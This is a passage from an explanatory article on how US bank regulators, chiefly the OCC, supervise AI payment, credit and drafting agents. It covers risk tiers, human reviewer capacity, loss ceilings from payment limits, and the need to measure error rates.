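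These placements follow the OCC's examples as others report them. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), which relies on a law firm's analysis, places autonomous payment bots in the top tier, Tier 1, and internal tools without customer data in the bottom tier. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), instant credit decisions are also in Tier 1, while AI-assisted underwriting and unprompted agent messages to customers are in Tier 2.

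The tier can change while the model stays the same. If the bank let the drafting assistant email customers on its own, the assistant would probably move from Tier 4 to Tier 2. A bank that retested only when the vendor updated the model would miss this change. The FDA's two axes of risk, independence and severity, would separate the two uses similarly. But the OCC also considers whether someone can undo a mistake, which matters a lot for payments.

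Requiring a person to approve every payment might lower the agent's tier if that person can review the payments properly. The OCC says reviewers need the expertise, information, time and authority to reject an action. If the agent prepares 240 payments a day, one reviewer working seven hours has 105 seconds for each. If the bank increased the volume tenfold without adding reviewers, that person would have about ten seconds for each payment, and their approval would be a weak control.

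### What limits on harm leave out

The payment agent's controls might include a maximum payment, a limit on payments per hour and a kill switch. These put a ceiling on the damage from one incident. If the agent can pay at most $m$ at a time and make $r$ payments an hour, and the bank takes $t$ hours to stop it, then

$$\text{loss} \le m\,r\,t$$

If the agent is limited to 30 payments an hour of up to $10,000 each, and the bank can stop it within two hours, the bank can lose at most $600,000. The bank can calculate this maximum without knowing how accurate the agent is. Unlike the results of any external validation of an agent, the maximum still holds after the model or prompt changes, as long as separate software enforces the limits.

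But the ceiling doesn't show whether the agent is any good. Compare two invented agents that each make 60,000 payments a year under these limits. Suppose a wrong payment costs $2,000 on average and the bank recovers nothing:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Wrong payments a year | 6 | 600 |
| Annual cost | $12,000 | $1.2 million |
| Maximum loss in a two-hour incident | $600,000 | $600,000 |

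Agent B would make two or three wrong payments on a typical working day. An automatic cut-off that stopped the agent after ten rejected payments in an hour would probably never trigger. According to the National Law Review article, the OCC is concerned that a system can run normally in a technical sense while acting wrongly. The usual alarms for a crashed system wouldn't detect that. The bank would need to measure the error rate to tell the two agents apart.

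The ceiling also depends on the controls working. Two hours is an assumption about how quickly somebody notices a problem. If nobody noticed for a week, the loss could be far greater. A bank therefore has to validate the controls, which is often easier than validating the agent. It can test a payment limit by trying to exceed it. It can test the reviewers by hiding known wrong payments among those awaiting approval and counting how many they catch. This is a fixed task with a known label, but it will overstate how well the reviewers catch the agent's real mistakes if the planted ones are easier to spot.

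A bank supervisor can reply that it only needs to know whether the harm is bounded. Its job is to ensure that the bank survives its mistakes and treats customers lawfully, and a bank that buys a poor drafting assistant wastes only its own money. Banks already limit the harm that new employees can do, without validating them externally. For example, a new payments clerk starts with a low payment limit and needs a second signature.

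This reply works well for the drafting assistant and for a single disastrous incident involving the payment agent, but less well for harms that build up slowly or fall on customers. A credit agent could reject creditworthy applicants from one neighbourhood for months without exceeding any limit on its actions. Finding that pattern requires comparing its decisions across groups of applicants. Stopping a payment agent can also do harm because suppliers still need to be paid, so the OCC suggests that banks test their fallback processes too.

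Limits should supplement outcomes analysis for real-time credit decisions, since the bank will eventually learn which borrowers repaid. A random audit can provide the missing error rate for the payment agent. The drafting assistant probably needs neither the limits nor the audit.

### Are existing tools enough?

The OCC holds that banks can manage these systems largely with their existing practices. It tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category and expects banks to manage it as part of their operational, compliance and credit risks. This has an obvious advantage, since a wrong payment harms the customer equally whether a clerk or an AI agent made it. State supervisors have taken a similar approach. Steptoe reports that their national association published a risk-based framework for examiners in September 2026.

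Others think the gap is too wide for that. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the April guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about agentic AI themselves. It cites a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and that standard insurance policies leave large gaps in cover. The growth figure is weak evidence about banks because it covers all such lawsuits and starts before ChatGPT existed, when there can't have been many. The insurance gaps matter more, since a bank has to bear any loss it can't insure.

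XSOC Corp, a company commenting on proposals from the Financial Stability Board, an international body, found it circular that the Board referred banks to the US guidance for managing model risk. That guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, although a footnote in it requires banks to govern such systems appropriately. A bank following the reference would learn that it must have controls, but not which ones.

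The November framework addresses part of this complaint. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* mentions permissions, human approval for important decisions, records detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent did, and ways to suspend it or reverse its actions. A bank could turn these into engineering tasks. But only the OCC issued the framework, so it doesn't direct the other two agencies' examiners. Its advice is also much less specific on measuring performance than on restricting what an agent can do.

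In April the three agencies also promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. It is unclear whether they have done so. Steptoe's account of the regulatory background, published on 16 November, covers the April guidance and the state framework but doesn't mention the request, although a short summary could have left it out. The agencies could use the request to ask banks for the error rates of agents in use and the test results that led the banks to approve those agents.
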